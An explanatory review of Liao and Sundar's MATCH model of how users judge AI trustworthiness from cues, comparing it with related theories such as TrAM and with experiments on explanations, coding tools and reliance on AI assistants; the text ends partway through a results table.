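# Liao and Sundar on Designing for Responsible Trust in AI

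## The paper's argument and the theories it draws on

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's judgment that they can depend on an AI system when something is at stake, as when a patient decides whether to act on a diagnosis from an app. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves, and researchers in psychology, computer science and communication study how they form this judgment. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), Q. Vera Liao and S. Shyam Sundar argue that people base it on cues, which are pieces of information in an interface or its documentation, such as an accuracy figure, an explanation, a certificate or a sleek layout. They conclude that whoever chooses the cues is responsible for the resulting trust. The paper is conceptual and presents a model and a hypothetical design case, but no experiment.

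Liao trained in human-computer interaction, worked at Microsoft Research in Canada when the paper came out, and is now an associate professor at the University of Michigan. Sundar is a professor of media effects at Penn State. Much of the paper's theory comes from that field, especially from research on how people decided which websites to believe.

Liao and Sundar think the debate about trustworthy AI has focused too much on principles. The European Commission's guidelines, for instance, describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and academic lists add fairness, explainability, privacy and security. An engineer can learn from these lists what a system needs to deserve trust, but not how a user would recognise that the system has it. Liao and Sundar call the principles "technocentric" and think they encourage a false picture of the "ideal user" as someone who assesses all the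 available information correctly.

### The argument

Their case runs in five steps.

1. Trust is a judgment that a person makes, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. Two people can judge the same system differently, and one of them can be wrong.
2. Users have no direct view of that property. They learn of it through cues.
3. Cues can mislead. A dishonest company can fake them, and an honest one can design them badly.
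4. Users differ in their ability and motivation to assess cues, so a cue that informs one person may mislead another.
5. Developers and designers choose the cues. They therefore answer for the trust that results.

The conceptual distinction between trust and trustworthiness has held up. It is one of six principles in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026). Another is that people infer trust from limited information, which may not reflect how good a system is. Everett and colleagues also note that some philosophers think people can only rely on an AI system, as they would on a chair, and cannot trust it, because trust requires a partner capable of good will or of honouring a commitment. They reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust whether or not the philosophers are right. That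 reply is enough for Liao and Sundar, who define trust as a judgment of dependability, which doesn't require the machine to have good will.

Whether users learn of a system's trustworthiness only through cues is an empirical question, but the definition of a cue partly settles it. Liao and Sundar count as a cue any information within a system that can contribute to a trust judgment, including the system's own output, so the claim is almost true by definition for what users learn inside the interface. Gossip, familiar brands and a general readiness to trust also influence users from outside it. Liao and Sundar acknowledge these influences but set them aside, along with trust in the company and trust in AI as a whole.

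The evidence that cues mislead is stronger. Liao and Sundar cite several experiments in which technically sound explanations of a model's output led people to trust or follow it too much. They stress the danger to novices, but experts can be misled too. In one study they cite, by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists came to trust models on poor grounds while using tools meant to make those models understandable.

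The last step of the argument is moral, so no experiment could establish it. It needs a principle, roughly that people share the blame for a misreading if they control the information others judge by and can foresee how it will be misread. Liao and Sundar base their appeal to the industry on this principle but do not defend it. The principle is plausible when the misreading is foreseeable. An honest designer can hardly be blamed for a misreading that nobody could have predicted, which may be why so much of the paper's practical advice is about finding out how the intended users read a cue. Liao and Sundar also call for regulation and for independent tools that would help users judge, so they do not put the whole burden on designers.

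### What trust rests on, and when it is accurate

To define the trustworthiness that people judge from cues, Liao and Sundar start from a scheme that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 for trust within organisations. In this scheme, a person trusts another on three grounds: ability (skill in the matter at hand), benevolence (motives that agree with one's own) and integrity (adherence to principles one accepts).

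A machine has no motives, so the scheme has to be adapted for automation. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on systems such as autopilots and process control, match ability with performance (what the automation does), integrity with process (how it works) and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it). Liao and Sundar apply this version to AI models, calling the three parts ability, process integrity and intention benevolence. They use the division to suggest why, in earlier experiments, making a model more transparent often raised trust in it even when people should not have relied on it. Those users may have trusted the model's process or its makers' intentions more, without thinking the model any more accurate.

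Lee and See also distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help achieve one's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour, and it depends on more than trust. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Everett and colleagues report the opposite gap in a study across several cultures. Participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they revised their own judgments about as much on the advice of either. Liao and Sundar limit their model to the attitude, but most of the harm comes through what people do, so better trust judgments would remove only part of it.

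Lee and See's most influential contribution is a vocabulary for how trust can go wrong. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. *Resolution* is how precisely trust varies with capability; it is poor when a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or to its capability at a particular moment (temporal specificity).

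However, a person's trust might match a system's merits by accident. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) exclude such cases by defining warranted trust causally. They treat all trust in AI as trust in a contract, an explicit or implicit expectation such as "this model predicts correctly" or "this model does not discriminate by race". A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person's trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the model's capability would change the trust.

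Their example is a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good models and good interfaces, so the two often occur together, but neither causes the other. If a user trusts a model because of its interface, that trust would remain however bad the model became, so it is unwarranted even when the model is excellent. Warranted trust can come from the model's visible reasoning, as with a doctor who cites respectable studies, or from its record, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses.

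Jacovi and colleagues remark that other writers sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", but the two are different. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), appropriate trust need not be warranted, and simple arithmetic shows that warranted trust can also be poorly calibrated. If trust *t* and trustworthiness *w* are both measured from 0 to 1, perfect calibration means *t* = *w*. Someone who gives every attractive-looking system a trust of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated towards one whose trustworthiness is 0.8, but the trust is unwarranted because it would stay at 0.8 if the model broke. Someone whose trust follows *t* = 0.5 + 0.5*w* has warranted trust because it changes with the model's trustworthiness, but they trust every imperfect system too much. For example, they give a trust of 0.7 to a system whose trustworthiness is 0.4.

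The difference matters for testing. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again; the size of the change indicates how far the trust is warranted. Liao and Sundar use this procedure to test calibration. But it measures changes in trust, so the second person in the example would pass while overtrusting nearly everything. A full test would also have to compare the level of trust with the level the system warrants. That would require a common scale, which nobody has for trust and, say, benevolence.

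### Shortcuts, and the lesson of the web

People have to interpret even a truthful cue, and Liao and Sundar explain how they do so using dual-process theories of persuasion, chiefly Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model. In these theories, people form attitudes either by examining the content of a message (systematic processing) or by noticing a cue and applying a rule of thumb (heuristic processing), such as "this message is long, so the case must be strong" or "an expert said it, so it is true." People who lack the motivation or ability to examine the content tend to fall back on such rules. Ability depends on time and attention as well as knowledge, so a doctor at the end of a shift may be no better able to examine the content than a patient.

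In these theories, relying on mental shortcuts is not a fault. Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, point to growing evidence that heuristics can work as well as more laborious methods. They also report a survey of 3,991 American adults who said they both double-checked facts and went by gut feeling when judging information online, so it would be a mistake to sort users into careful and careless ones.

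The web studies show which shortcuts people use. In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) had 2,684 people each compare two live websites on a similar topic, drawn from a set of 100, and comment on how credible they found them. The researchers found 18 kinds of cue in the 2,440 comments. "Design look" was the most common, appearing in 46.1 percent of comments, ahead of the structure of the information (28.5 percent) and its focus (25.1 percent). Fewer than 1 percent mentioned a privacy policy, although people in an earlier telephone poll had called such policies vital. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts judging sites in their own fields cared much less about appearance and more about the quality of the information.

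These figures show what people noticed and chose to write down, not how much the look of a site changed anyone's belief. Fogg draws this distinction in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory* (2003), which holds that a feature affects credibility only if the user notices it and then interprets it. The comments are mainly evidence of noticing. He also mentions an experiment in which typographical errors damaged a site's credibility more when the user's need for information was more critical. This result is hard to square with a simple reading of the dual-process theories, since motivated users evidently notice more of a site's surface features.

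*Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online* (Metzger, Flanagin and Medders, 2010) draws on focus groups with 109 participants in total. The rules of thumb that came up, some of them quite sensible, included trusting a site with a familiar name, trusting what others recommend, checking whether several sites agree, and being suspicious of a site that seems to want to sell something.

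Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, traces such cues to a technology's affordances, the displayed properties that suggest how someone can use it. An affordance supplies a cue, the cue triggers a heuristic, and the heuristic leads to an estimate of quality and so to a judgment of credibility. For example, when a shop's website offers a live chat with an agent, the visitor thinks of good service and infers that the information on the site is good as well. The model is named after four affordances, under which Sundar lists 29 heuristics.

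| Affordance | What it covers | Heuristics listed | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | Text, sound, pictures, video | 8 | Realism: what I can see is more believable than what I only read about |
| Agency | Who or what appears to be the source | 6 | Bandwagon: if others think it is good, so should I |
| Interactivity | What the user can do and change | 9 | Control: a system that I can adjust deserves more credit |
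| Navigability | Links, menus, search results | 6 | Prominence: the first result is the best |

One agency heuristic that applies directly to AI is the "machine heuristic", the assumption that a machine is objective and has no ideology. Sundar uses it to explain the result of an experiment he ran with Nass, in which people rated identical online news stories higher in quality when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them.

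Most of the 29 heuristics have less evidence behind them than that, and the list is best read as a set of hypotheses. Sundar says it is not exhaustive and that one affordance can trigger heuristics with opposite effects. The realism heuristic predicts that people will believe video over text, but in several studies college-age participants rated text more favourably. Sundar explains this with an "old-media heuristic", by which people give a page that resembles a newspaper the authority of a newspaper. Because the model has a heuristic for either result, it is better at explaining findings than at predicting them, and designers have to test a new cue on users to learn its effect.

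Liao and Sundar mainly take from this work its attitude to surface features. In 2008 Sundar thought it "a wasteful endeavor" to train young people to ignore the look and feel of a site, and preferred to make those features lead to accurate judgments. The 2022 paper extends that strategy to AI. The analogy between websites and AI is reasonable but unproven. A visitor may glance at a website once, but someone who uses an AI system every day sees it succeed and fail, at least where they can tell the difference, so first impressions may matter less. Liao and Sundar say that conceptual analysis is not enough and call for studies of what people notice in AI systems, like earlier studies of the web.

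### What "responsible trust" means

Liao and Sundar do not formally define "responsible trust," so its meaning has to be inferred from what they demand of technology creators. Creators must communicate the model's trustworthiness attributes truthfully and comprehensively, and use cues from which the intended users are likely to form well-calibrated judgments. On this reading, responsible trust is trust that matches what the system deserves and that users form from honest cues they are able to judge. "Responsible" describes the designers more than the users. It also reflects a concern for equality, because Liao and Sundar want people with little expertise or time to be able to calibrate their trust too.

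The two demands can conflict. Full documentation of a medical model may be truthful and complete, yet leave a patient with only the impression that a product with such long documentation must have been made carefully. A short summary might help the same patient judge the model better, but it would have to leave things out, and the designer would be deciding for the patient what matters.

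## The MATCH model and how others have extended it

A designer deciding what to show such a patient needs to know how people use information about an AI model to judge it. Liao and Sundar describe this process in their MATCH model. The name combines the AI model (M), the affordances (A) that carry trustworthiness cues (TC) and the heuristics (H) that users apply to those cues.

### From the AI model to the user's judgment

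The MATCH model starts with three attributes that make an AI model deserve trust. *Ability* includes accuracy, fairness (equal performance for different groups of people), robustness to changed or poisoned data, and improvability (the capacity to learn from users' input). *Intention benevolence* covers what the makers intend the model to be used for and whether they set out to respect requirements such as privacy. *Process integrity* is how well the model's way of working suits the user's goal, so a model that reaches good answers through flawed logic lacks it.

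In MATCH, a published accuracy figure counts as a cue. Developers calculate it from test data as an estimate of one of these attributes. Even an honest estimate can be wrong for a particular user, for instance if the test data came from a different kind of patient.

Cues reach the user through three affordances:

- *AI-generated content* is the model's output, such as a label, a score or a piece of text. It is direct evidence of ability for anyone who can check it.
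- *Transparency* covers displays that help people understand the model, including performance metrics, explanations of outputs, documentation and the results of audits. These can bear on all three attributes.
- *Interaction* covers how people can use the system, including its look, its medium, its settings and any contact it offers with other users.

Liao and Sundar do not think disclosure in itself makes an AI system better, though lists of principles for trustworthy AI often include transparency as if it did. A developer who reports that a model misses four tumours in ten has been transparent about a bad model. The report should lower trust in the model, but it can do so only if it is truthful and the reader understands it. Disclosure might improve a system indirectly, because developers who expect scrutiny may take more care, but the system would then be more trustworthy because of that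 care.

Cues from interaction are the easiest to overlook. In Liao and Sundar's hypothetical symptom-checking app, users trust the system partly because it looks sleek and collects their symptoms through a chatbot. The designers could replace the chatbot with a form without changing the diagnostic model, so the chat format is not evidence about the model. It is still a cue, because cues are defined by what influences users, whether or not it should. Output and presentation are harder to separate in a language model whose product is conversation, because its fluent prose is both.

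At the end of the chain, the user either examines a cue carefully or applies a rule of thumb, as in the dual-process theories. Liao and Sundar collect several such rules from earlier research.

| Heuristic | Rule of thumb | A cue that might trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Machines are more reliable than people | A diagnosis that visibly comes from an AI |
| Authority | What an authority approves is dependable | A certificate from a regulator |
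| Endorsement | What others rate highly is good | A doctor's positive rating |
| Numeric | Numbers are a sign of algorithmic intelligence | A display of scores |
| Explainability | A system that can explain itself is capable | An explanation of an output |

### How a sound explanation can mislead

Suppose an app identifies mushrooms from photographs and correctly outlines the features that counted most towards its answer. The attribute is process integrity, the affordance is transparency, and the cue is the outlined photograph. An experienced forager can check whether those features distinguish the species, but a beginner can't, and may instead assume that an app that explains its answers must be good at identifying mushrooms. The beginner would then be judging the app's ability from information about its process, and would reach the same conclusion if the app had outlined the wrong features.

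Some evidence for such shortcuts comes from *The Who in XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI) by Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), which Liao co-wrote. MATCH draws on an earlier version of the paper. The researchers recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that took the same actions, including the same failures, and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One robot gave reasons in English, another only announced each action ("I will move right"), and the third displayed unlabelled Q-values, which are the algorithm's estimates of how useful each possible action would be. Participants then ranked the robots on five measures, including how intelligent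 each one seemed and how confident they were that it could do the task, and explained their rankings in writing.

The robot that gave reasons did best overall. Its odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the announcing robot, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the numerical one. But the students ranked the numerical robot more intelligent than the announcing robot, even though they found it harder to understand. The people without AI knowledge preferred the announcing robot to the numerical one on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference.

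The written answers suggest why. Many students took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work and thought they could use them to find faults, but Q-values do not show why one action is better than another. Some non-experts were impressed because the numbers baffled them. One wrote of the robot's incomprehensible output, "I deemed it to be intelligent", though all three robots ran on the same algorithm. *Explainability Pitfalls (2021)*, which discusses the same study, notes that the researchers had shown the numbers in good faith, so an explanation can create undue trust even when nobody means to deceive.

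These results complicate the idea that novices are the ones at risk. The students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice those of the other group. The non-experts, for their part, preferred reasons to bare announcements only when ranking friendliness, so the explainability heuristic had little visible effect on the people it is supposed to mislead. (A direct comparison found no significant difference between the groups in how they ranked the robot that gave reasons.)

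The study provides stronger evidence that a display can change impressions than that it causes harmful overtrust. The rankings show which robot participants preferred, but not how much they trusted any of them, and participants had nothing real at stake. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to have an AI background, so something else about the students may explain the difference.

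### Trust beyond the individual user

MATCH leaves out trust in the company, trust in AI in general, the user's behaviour and the wider social setting, but these can still affect what it covers. For example, someone who distrusts a company may dismiss its accuracy figures even when they are true.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *It would work for me too*, call MATCH's focus on individual users an important limitation because it leaves out their social setting. They interviewed 17 software developers who used AI coding tools such as GitHub Copilot and followed online discussions about the tools. The developers had based their expectations of the tools on other people's experience. One read that a tool called Tabnine had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in a file, expected it to automate much of the work, and gave up on it in disappointment. Another saw a video of a different tool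 both succeeding and failing, and set more modest expectations. The developers found posts most useful when they showed realistic projects, included failures and gave enough detail for others to repeat the attempt.

Based on these interviews, Cheng and colleagues add two pathways to MATCH. In *collective sensemaking*, people pool their experiences to work out what a tool can do, which makes up for how few cases each person sees alone. With *community heuristics*, they judge a particular suggestion by signals from other users, such as votes or the expertise of whoever recommends it.

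In 11 further sessions, the researchers showed developers mock-ups of Copilot with such signals built in. One participant, seeing that 578 other people had encountered a suggestion, decided to "take advantage of it as well". Another objected that other people's acceptance had nothing to do with their own code. A third said they often rejected suggestions just because they were experimenting. The study shows that communities influence developers' trust, but it did not measure whether they make that trust more accurate, and following strangers could easily make it less accurate.

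The criticism of MATCH is only partly fair. Liao and Sundar count other users' reviews as cues and call for more social sources of evidence. However, they define a cue as information *within* a system, so MATCH leaves out YouTube videos and Reddit arguments, however much they affect trust. Collective sensemaking accounts for these outside sources.

The same research team also studied what the coding tools themselves offer. For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked 17 engineers at a large technology company to record for a week the moments when a tool satisfied, disappointed or surprised them, and then interviewed them. The engineers' reasons for trust fitted the three attributes in MATCH, though Liao and Sundar apply benevolence to the makers' intentions, while the engineers judged whether the tool's behaviour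 served their own goals, including long-term ones. One who had accepted good suggestions for some time worried about losing their "programming muscles". Trust also depended on the task. Another engineer trusted Copilot for a proof of concept but not for production code.

Wang and colleagues conclude that these tools lack affordances for judging trustworthiness. In MATCH's terms, though, every suggestion is already a cue to the tool's ability. The engineers could not assess these cues efficiently, and one spent half an hour finding a single extra bracket in a long suggestion. Without reliable information about where a tool was strong or weak, they relied on personal experience, and failures weighed heavily. One engineer said it took three good recommendations to build trust and one bad one to lose it. The engineers also struggled to tell the tool what they wanted and when they wanted help.

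Wang and colleagues showed 12 more developers their sketches of three remedies: a dashboard of usage statistics, indicators of the model's confidence in its code, and controls for setting the tool's role and choosing which files it considers. Participants liked the idea of seeing how much time the tool had saved them, though some expected the statistics to be hard to interpret. The researchers used the sketches to prompt discussion and did not test whether any of the remedies improves judgment.

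### A rival model of accuracy

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, concentrate on accuracy. Their Trustworthiness Assessment Model (TrAM) adapts psychological theories of how people judge one another's character. Someone who meets a talkative person in colourful clothes may infer that the person is an extravert. In the same way, a user infers a system's trustworthiness from cues, and the accuracy of the inference depends on four things:

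- *Relevance* is how closely a cue is related to the system's actual trustworthiness. The popularity of a brand is only weakly related to it.
- *Availability* is whether the user has access to the cue. The quality of the training data would be informative, but users often cannot find it out.
- *Detection* is whether the user notices the cue. Information behind an inconspicuous link is available but easy to miss.
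- *Utilization* is whether the user interprets the cue correctly and gives it the right weight. Lay people seem to give a few experiences of their own more weight than large-scale tests.

This division helps locate a fault. The mushroom app's explanation is relevant and available, and the beginner notices it, but it fails at utilization. A chat format influences trust without being relevant to trustworthiness. Good documentation that nobody opens fails at detection, so rewriting it more clearly would not help.

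| | MATCH | TrAM |
|---|---|---|
| What deserves trust | The model's ability, intention benevolence and process integrity | How far the system meets a particular person's standards |
| Where cues come from | AI-generated content, transparency and interaction | The system (primary cues) and other people's assessments of it (secondary cues) |
| Access and noticing | No separate stages, though prominence matters | Availability and detection |
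| Interpretation | Systematic or heuristic processing, with named heuristics | Utilization, which depends on biases, attitudes and knowledge |
| Other people | A source of cues such as reviews and audits | A network in which one person's assessment produces cues for the next |

The two models differ most over what it means to deserve trust. In TrAM, even a system's *actual* trustworthiness is relative to the person judging it. Suppose a light-skinned person and a dark-skinned person both require a system to recognise skin cancer with 90 percent accuracy. If it achieves 95 percent on light skin but 80 percent on dark skin, it is trustworthy only for the light-skinned person. People's standards can also differ, so a novice who wants a system that outperforms them may be right to accept 85 percent accuracy, while an expert may need 95.

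This allows two users to disagree without either being mistaken, which is often realistic. It also means that a system becomes more trustworthy when its user lowers their standards, an odd consequence that Schlicker and colleagues accept. MATCH largely avoids this by treating trustworthiness as a property of the model, although Liao and Sundar say that the standard for process integrity depends on the context and the user.

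TrAM also describes how assessments pass from one person to the next. A developer tests a system and publishes some of the results. A certification body uses them in its own assessment and issues a label, a manager adopts the system partly because of the label, and an employee sees that colleagues are happy using it. Each of these secondary cues saves the next person work, but it also reflects the standards of whoever produced it. For example, Alice may call a system fair because it treats everyone equally. Bob, who thinks people who contribute more should receive more, may take her word without realising that she means something different by "fair". The same can happen in the online communities that Cheng and colleagues studied, where a developer may rely on a stranger's verdict without knowing what the stranger wanted from the tool.

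Schlicker and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that explicitly sets out how people assess a system's trustworthiness and what makes their assessments accurate. This is too strong, because MATCH, published three years earlier, explicitly links a model's attributes to a user's judgment through cues, and Liao and Sundar discuss when that judgment is likely to be accurate. Schlicker and colleagues cite Liao and Sundar's paper several times, including when they explain what cues are. A narrower claim would hold, since TrAM separates the conditions for accuracy more finely and explains how assessments spread. MATCH is more useful for understanding why someone misreads a cue, because it identifies the rule of thumb behind the mistake. Both are conceptual proposals, so the choice between them rests more on usefulness than on evidence.

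### Agents that work out of sight

MATCH treats the model's output as the most direct evidence of its ability. An AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks for a user, may show the user little besides the final result. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) argue that such agents need less routine back-and-forth with users but should explain more. Their position paper doesn't include an experiment.

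Jang and Sundar expect users to lose track of who is responsible for what. An agent in charge of publicity for a product launch might question a manager about the plans, select relevant news coverage, help draft a message to a journalist, and publish posts on its own, thereby conversing, curating, co-writing and creating within a single task. Users may then be unsure whether the AI is the source of a decision or only a channel for their own wishes. Jang and Sundar think users will scrutinise the AI less if they see it as a channel.

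MATCH assumes a single underlying model for simplicity, so it also leaves out cues produced by systems made of several agents. When sub-agents agree, users may apply a *consensus heuristic* and trust the result because several agents reached it. When the interface presents the sub-agents as specialists, users may apply the authority heuristic. But agreement is strong evidence only if the agents' errors are independent. If three independent agents are each wrong 10 percent of the time, all three will be wrong in only 0.1 percent of cases. If they share a model and a flawed source, that figure could be as high as 10 percent. A user who sees only that they agree cannot tell which case applies.

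Jang and Sundar propose three types of explanation:

- *Action-process explanations* describe what the system did or plans to do, in what order, why and in which role. They help most before the work begins, when the user can still correct a misunderstanding.
- *Uncertainty explanations* identify assumptions, weak sources and the steps most likely to be unreliable, because an early mistake can carry through to the result.
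- *Coordination explanations* describe how the agents divided the work, whether they were independent and how they settled disagreements.

All three belong to the transparency affordance in MATCH, but they extend it from explaining how a model reached an output to explaining what an agent did. Jang and Sundar acknowledge that poorly designed explanations can still cause overtrust, and they criticise ChatGPT's agent mode for showing more steps than users could review. A list of specialist sub-agents and their checks might even strengthen the consensus and authority heuristics that a coordination explanation should counteract.

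Their solution is to let users choose which explanations they see and when. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people who could adjust the tone and length of an AI's answers felt more in control and found the AI more credible. However, users can find an AI more credible without it being more accurate, and users who do not suspect a problem have little reason to ask for the explanation that would reveal it.

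## When a cue leads to deserved trust

Users can like an explanation, and the explanation can be accurate, without their judgment of the system improving. Liao and Sundar therefore set a stricter standard. They call a trustworthiness cue *warranted* if it meets three conditions:

- *Truthfulness:* the system's creators use it truthfully and do not intend to deceive.
- *Relevance:* it reflects the model's ability, intention benevolence or process integrity.
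- *Calibration:* it leads the target users to a well-calibrated judgment of the attribute it reflects.

Because the last condition refers to the target users, a cue can be warranted for doctors and unwarranted for patients.

The relevance condition covers both facts about the model itself and *model-extrinsic* cues, such as user reviews and audits, which come from outside the model's development but still provide evidence about the model. It excludes the look of the interface. Designers often can't remove irrelevant cues, because an attractive layout has other uses, but Liao and Sundar suggest making these cues less prominent while users form their first judgments, or telling users that the design comes from a template.

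Jacovi and colleagues call a person's trust "warranted" when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Liao and Sundar apply the word to cues that are likely to produce such trust in a group of users. For example, an experienced forager might form warranted trust from the mushroom app's explanations, but the explanations would not be a warranted cue if the app were meant for beginners.

### Testing whether trust follows quality

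To test whether a cue meets the calibration condition, Liao and Sundar recommend a method that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, in which researchers change the model's quality and check whether trust changes accordingly. Researchers might weaken the model, improve it, or replace it with an oracle that is always right.

In an example with invented numbers, researchers build two versions of a diagnostic model, one 60 percent accurate and the other 90 percent, and users rate their trust from 1 to 7. When the interface shows the measured accuracy, mean trust is 3.0 for the weaker model and 5.0 for the stronger one. When it shows a general statement about the company's high standards, the means are 5.0 and 5.2. The accuracy figure is the better cue, because users who see only the statement trust the weaker model almost as much as the stronger one.

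The researchers would also need groups who use each model without either cue, since people may notice for themselves that one gives better diagnoses. If mean trust in those groups was 3.5 for the worse model and 4.5 for the better one, the accuracy figure would account for only one point of the two-point difference in trust among people who saw it.

*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for monitoring trust while people use an AI system. It measures the level of trust instead of how trust changes. It subtracts the machine's estimated trustworthiness from the person's estimated trust, and classifies the person as overtrusting or undertrusting if the gap exceeds a chosen threshold.

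Without a common scale, such a comparison can mislead. Suppose we convert the invented ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1. With the accuracy figure, trust is 0.33 for the model with an accuracy of 0.60 and 0.67 for the one with 0.90, so users undertrust both by more than 0.2. With the company's statement, trust is 0.67 and 0.70, which is closer to the model's accuracy in both cases. The conversion makes the worse cue look better, even though a user who rates trust at 5 out of 7 doesn't mean that the model is 67 percent accurate. The test of change needs no such conversion.

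Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on conversational AI in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, though they measured reliance instead of trust. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and answered those five again. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on it.

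When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent respectively, so a record of bad advice did not reduce the assistant's influence. Participants could seldom check the arguments themselves because the questions were hard; in a preliminary study, people chose the right one of two answers only 47 percent of the time. When users can't check an AI system's arguments, daily use will correct a mistaken first impression only if they find out whether its answers were right.

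### The shortcut

Liao and Sundar accept that formal testing is expensive and that its results may not apply to other users or settings. As a shortcut, they suggest that a cue is likely to be well calibrated if *either* of the following holds:

- The target users have the ability and motivation to process it systematically.
- It does not trigger an unfounded heuristic.

Whether a heuristic is unfounded depends on who uses it. Many people think better of an AI system when it agrees with them. This is reasonable for an expert, whose own judgment is usually right, but not for a novice.

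Neither half of the shortcut is sufficient, and Liao and Sundar claim only that each makes calibration more likely. Careful users can still go wrong if the information is poor or they misunderstand it, like the AI students who thought they could find a robot's faults in its Q-values. A footnote that nobody reads satisfies the other half because it triggers no unfounded heuristic, but it has no effect on trust and so can't calibrate it. The condition should require the cue to trigger a *founded* heuristic, one that usually gives the right result for these users.

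Designers also need to know which heuristics are well founded, which depends on how well people's judgments match the quality of systems. They can skip their own test of this only if someone else has already run a similar one.

### A hypothetical symptom checker

Liao and Sundar illustrate the shortcut with HealthChecker, their hypothetical symptom-checking app, which suggests diagnoses of common diseases and sends them to the patient's doctor for verification. Its designers have two typical users in mind. Eric is a patient who needs a diagnosis a few times a year, has no expertise in medicine or AI, and likes new technology. Jessie is a primary care doctor who is cautious about AI.

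The designers begin by listing the attributes users should know about, including accuracy, fairness and privacy protection. Next, they choose cues to communicate these attributes and look for other cues users may notice. They reject the sleek layout and the chatbot as evidence about the model because neither meets the relevance condition. Finally, they estimate how likely each remaining cue is to lead each user to calibrated trust.

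| Cue | Eric (patient) | Jessie (doctor) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested diagnosis | Low | High |
| Performance metrics | Medium | Medium |
| Explanation of the diagnosis | Low | High |
| Documentation | High | High |
| Customization (choosing which personal data to provide) | Medium-high | Medium |
| Doctors' ratings | High | Not applicable |

Liao and Sundar based these ratings on their own judgment, informed by earlier research, rather than on data. They advise real designers to watch people like Eric and Jessie think aloud while using the app.

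Medical knowledge makes the biggest difference. Jessie can compare the app's diagnosis and its reasons with her own, while Eric may trust the diagnosis because it matches his guess. Liao and Sundar suggest showing Eric several possible diagnoses and how uncertain each one is, but they add that people like him may misread the uncertainty too.

The high rating of the documentation for Eric is harder to accept. The designers expect him to read only an overview, which includes a certificate from the company's internal review board. Liao and Sundar consider the authority heuristic well founded here. But the board certifies its own company's product, and it reviews compliance with regulations and ethical principles, such as fairness and privacy. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that the diagnoses are correct, though Eric could easily take it as strong evidence. If the board would certify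 the model whether it was 60 or 90 percent accurate, the certificate could not help him tell which version he had. The certificate would deserve a high rating only if the board often rejected poor models and Eric understood what it had checked.

### What experiments have found

Experiments on other systems have tested several similar cues. An early one concerned the origin of a model's training data, which HealthChecker describes in its documentation. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a sample of the labelled photographs that had supposedly trained an AI to recognise facial expressions. For some participants all the labels were correct, and for the others half were wrong. Some then saw the AI classify two white and two Black faces, either all correctly or with both Black faces wrong, while the rest saw no results. (The researchers also varied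 whether participants labelled some photographs themselves, which made little difference.)

Correct labels raised the perceived credibility of the training data by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale, and people who found the data more credible trusted the AI more. Through this increase in credibility, correct labels raised *cognitive trust* (belief in the AI's competence) by 0.66 points, *affective trust* (an emotional bond) by 1.46 and *behavioural trust* (stated willingness to act on its output) by 1.97.

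Among participants who saw the biased results, the effect of good data on cognitive trust, or how competent they thought the AI was, fell to about 0.05 points. The effect on behavioural trust, or how willing they were to follow the AI, was still between 1.4 and 1.8 points. Truthful information about training data can therefore increase trust in a model that does not deserve it. However, participants saw only four classifications, and the researchers measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

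There is better evidence about what people do when they are given explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which Liao co-wrote, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions each. With each question, participants saw an answer from Theta, a fictional language model that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources, and recorded how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

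| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

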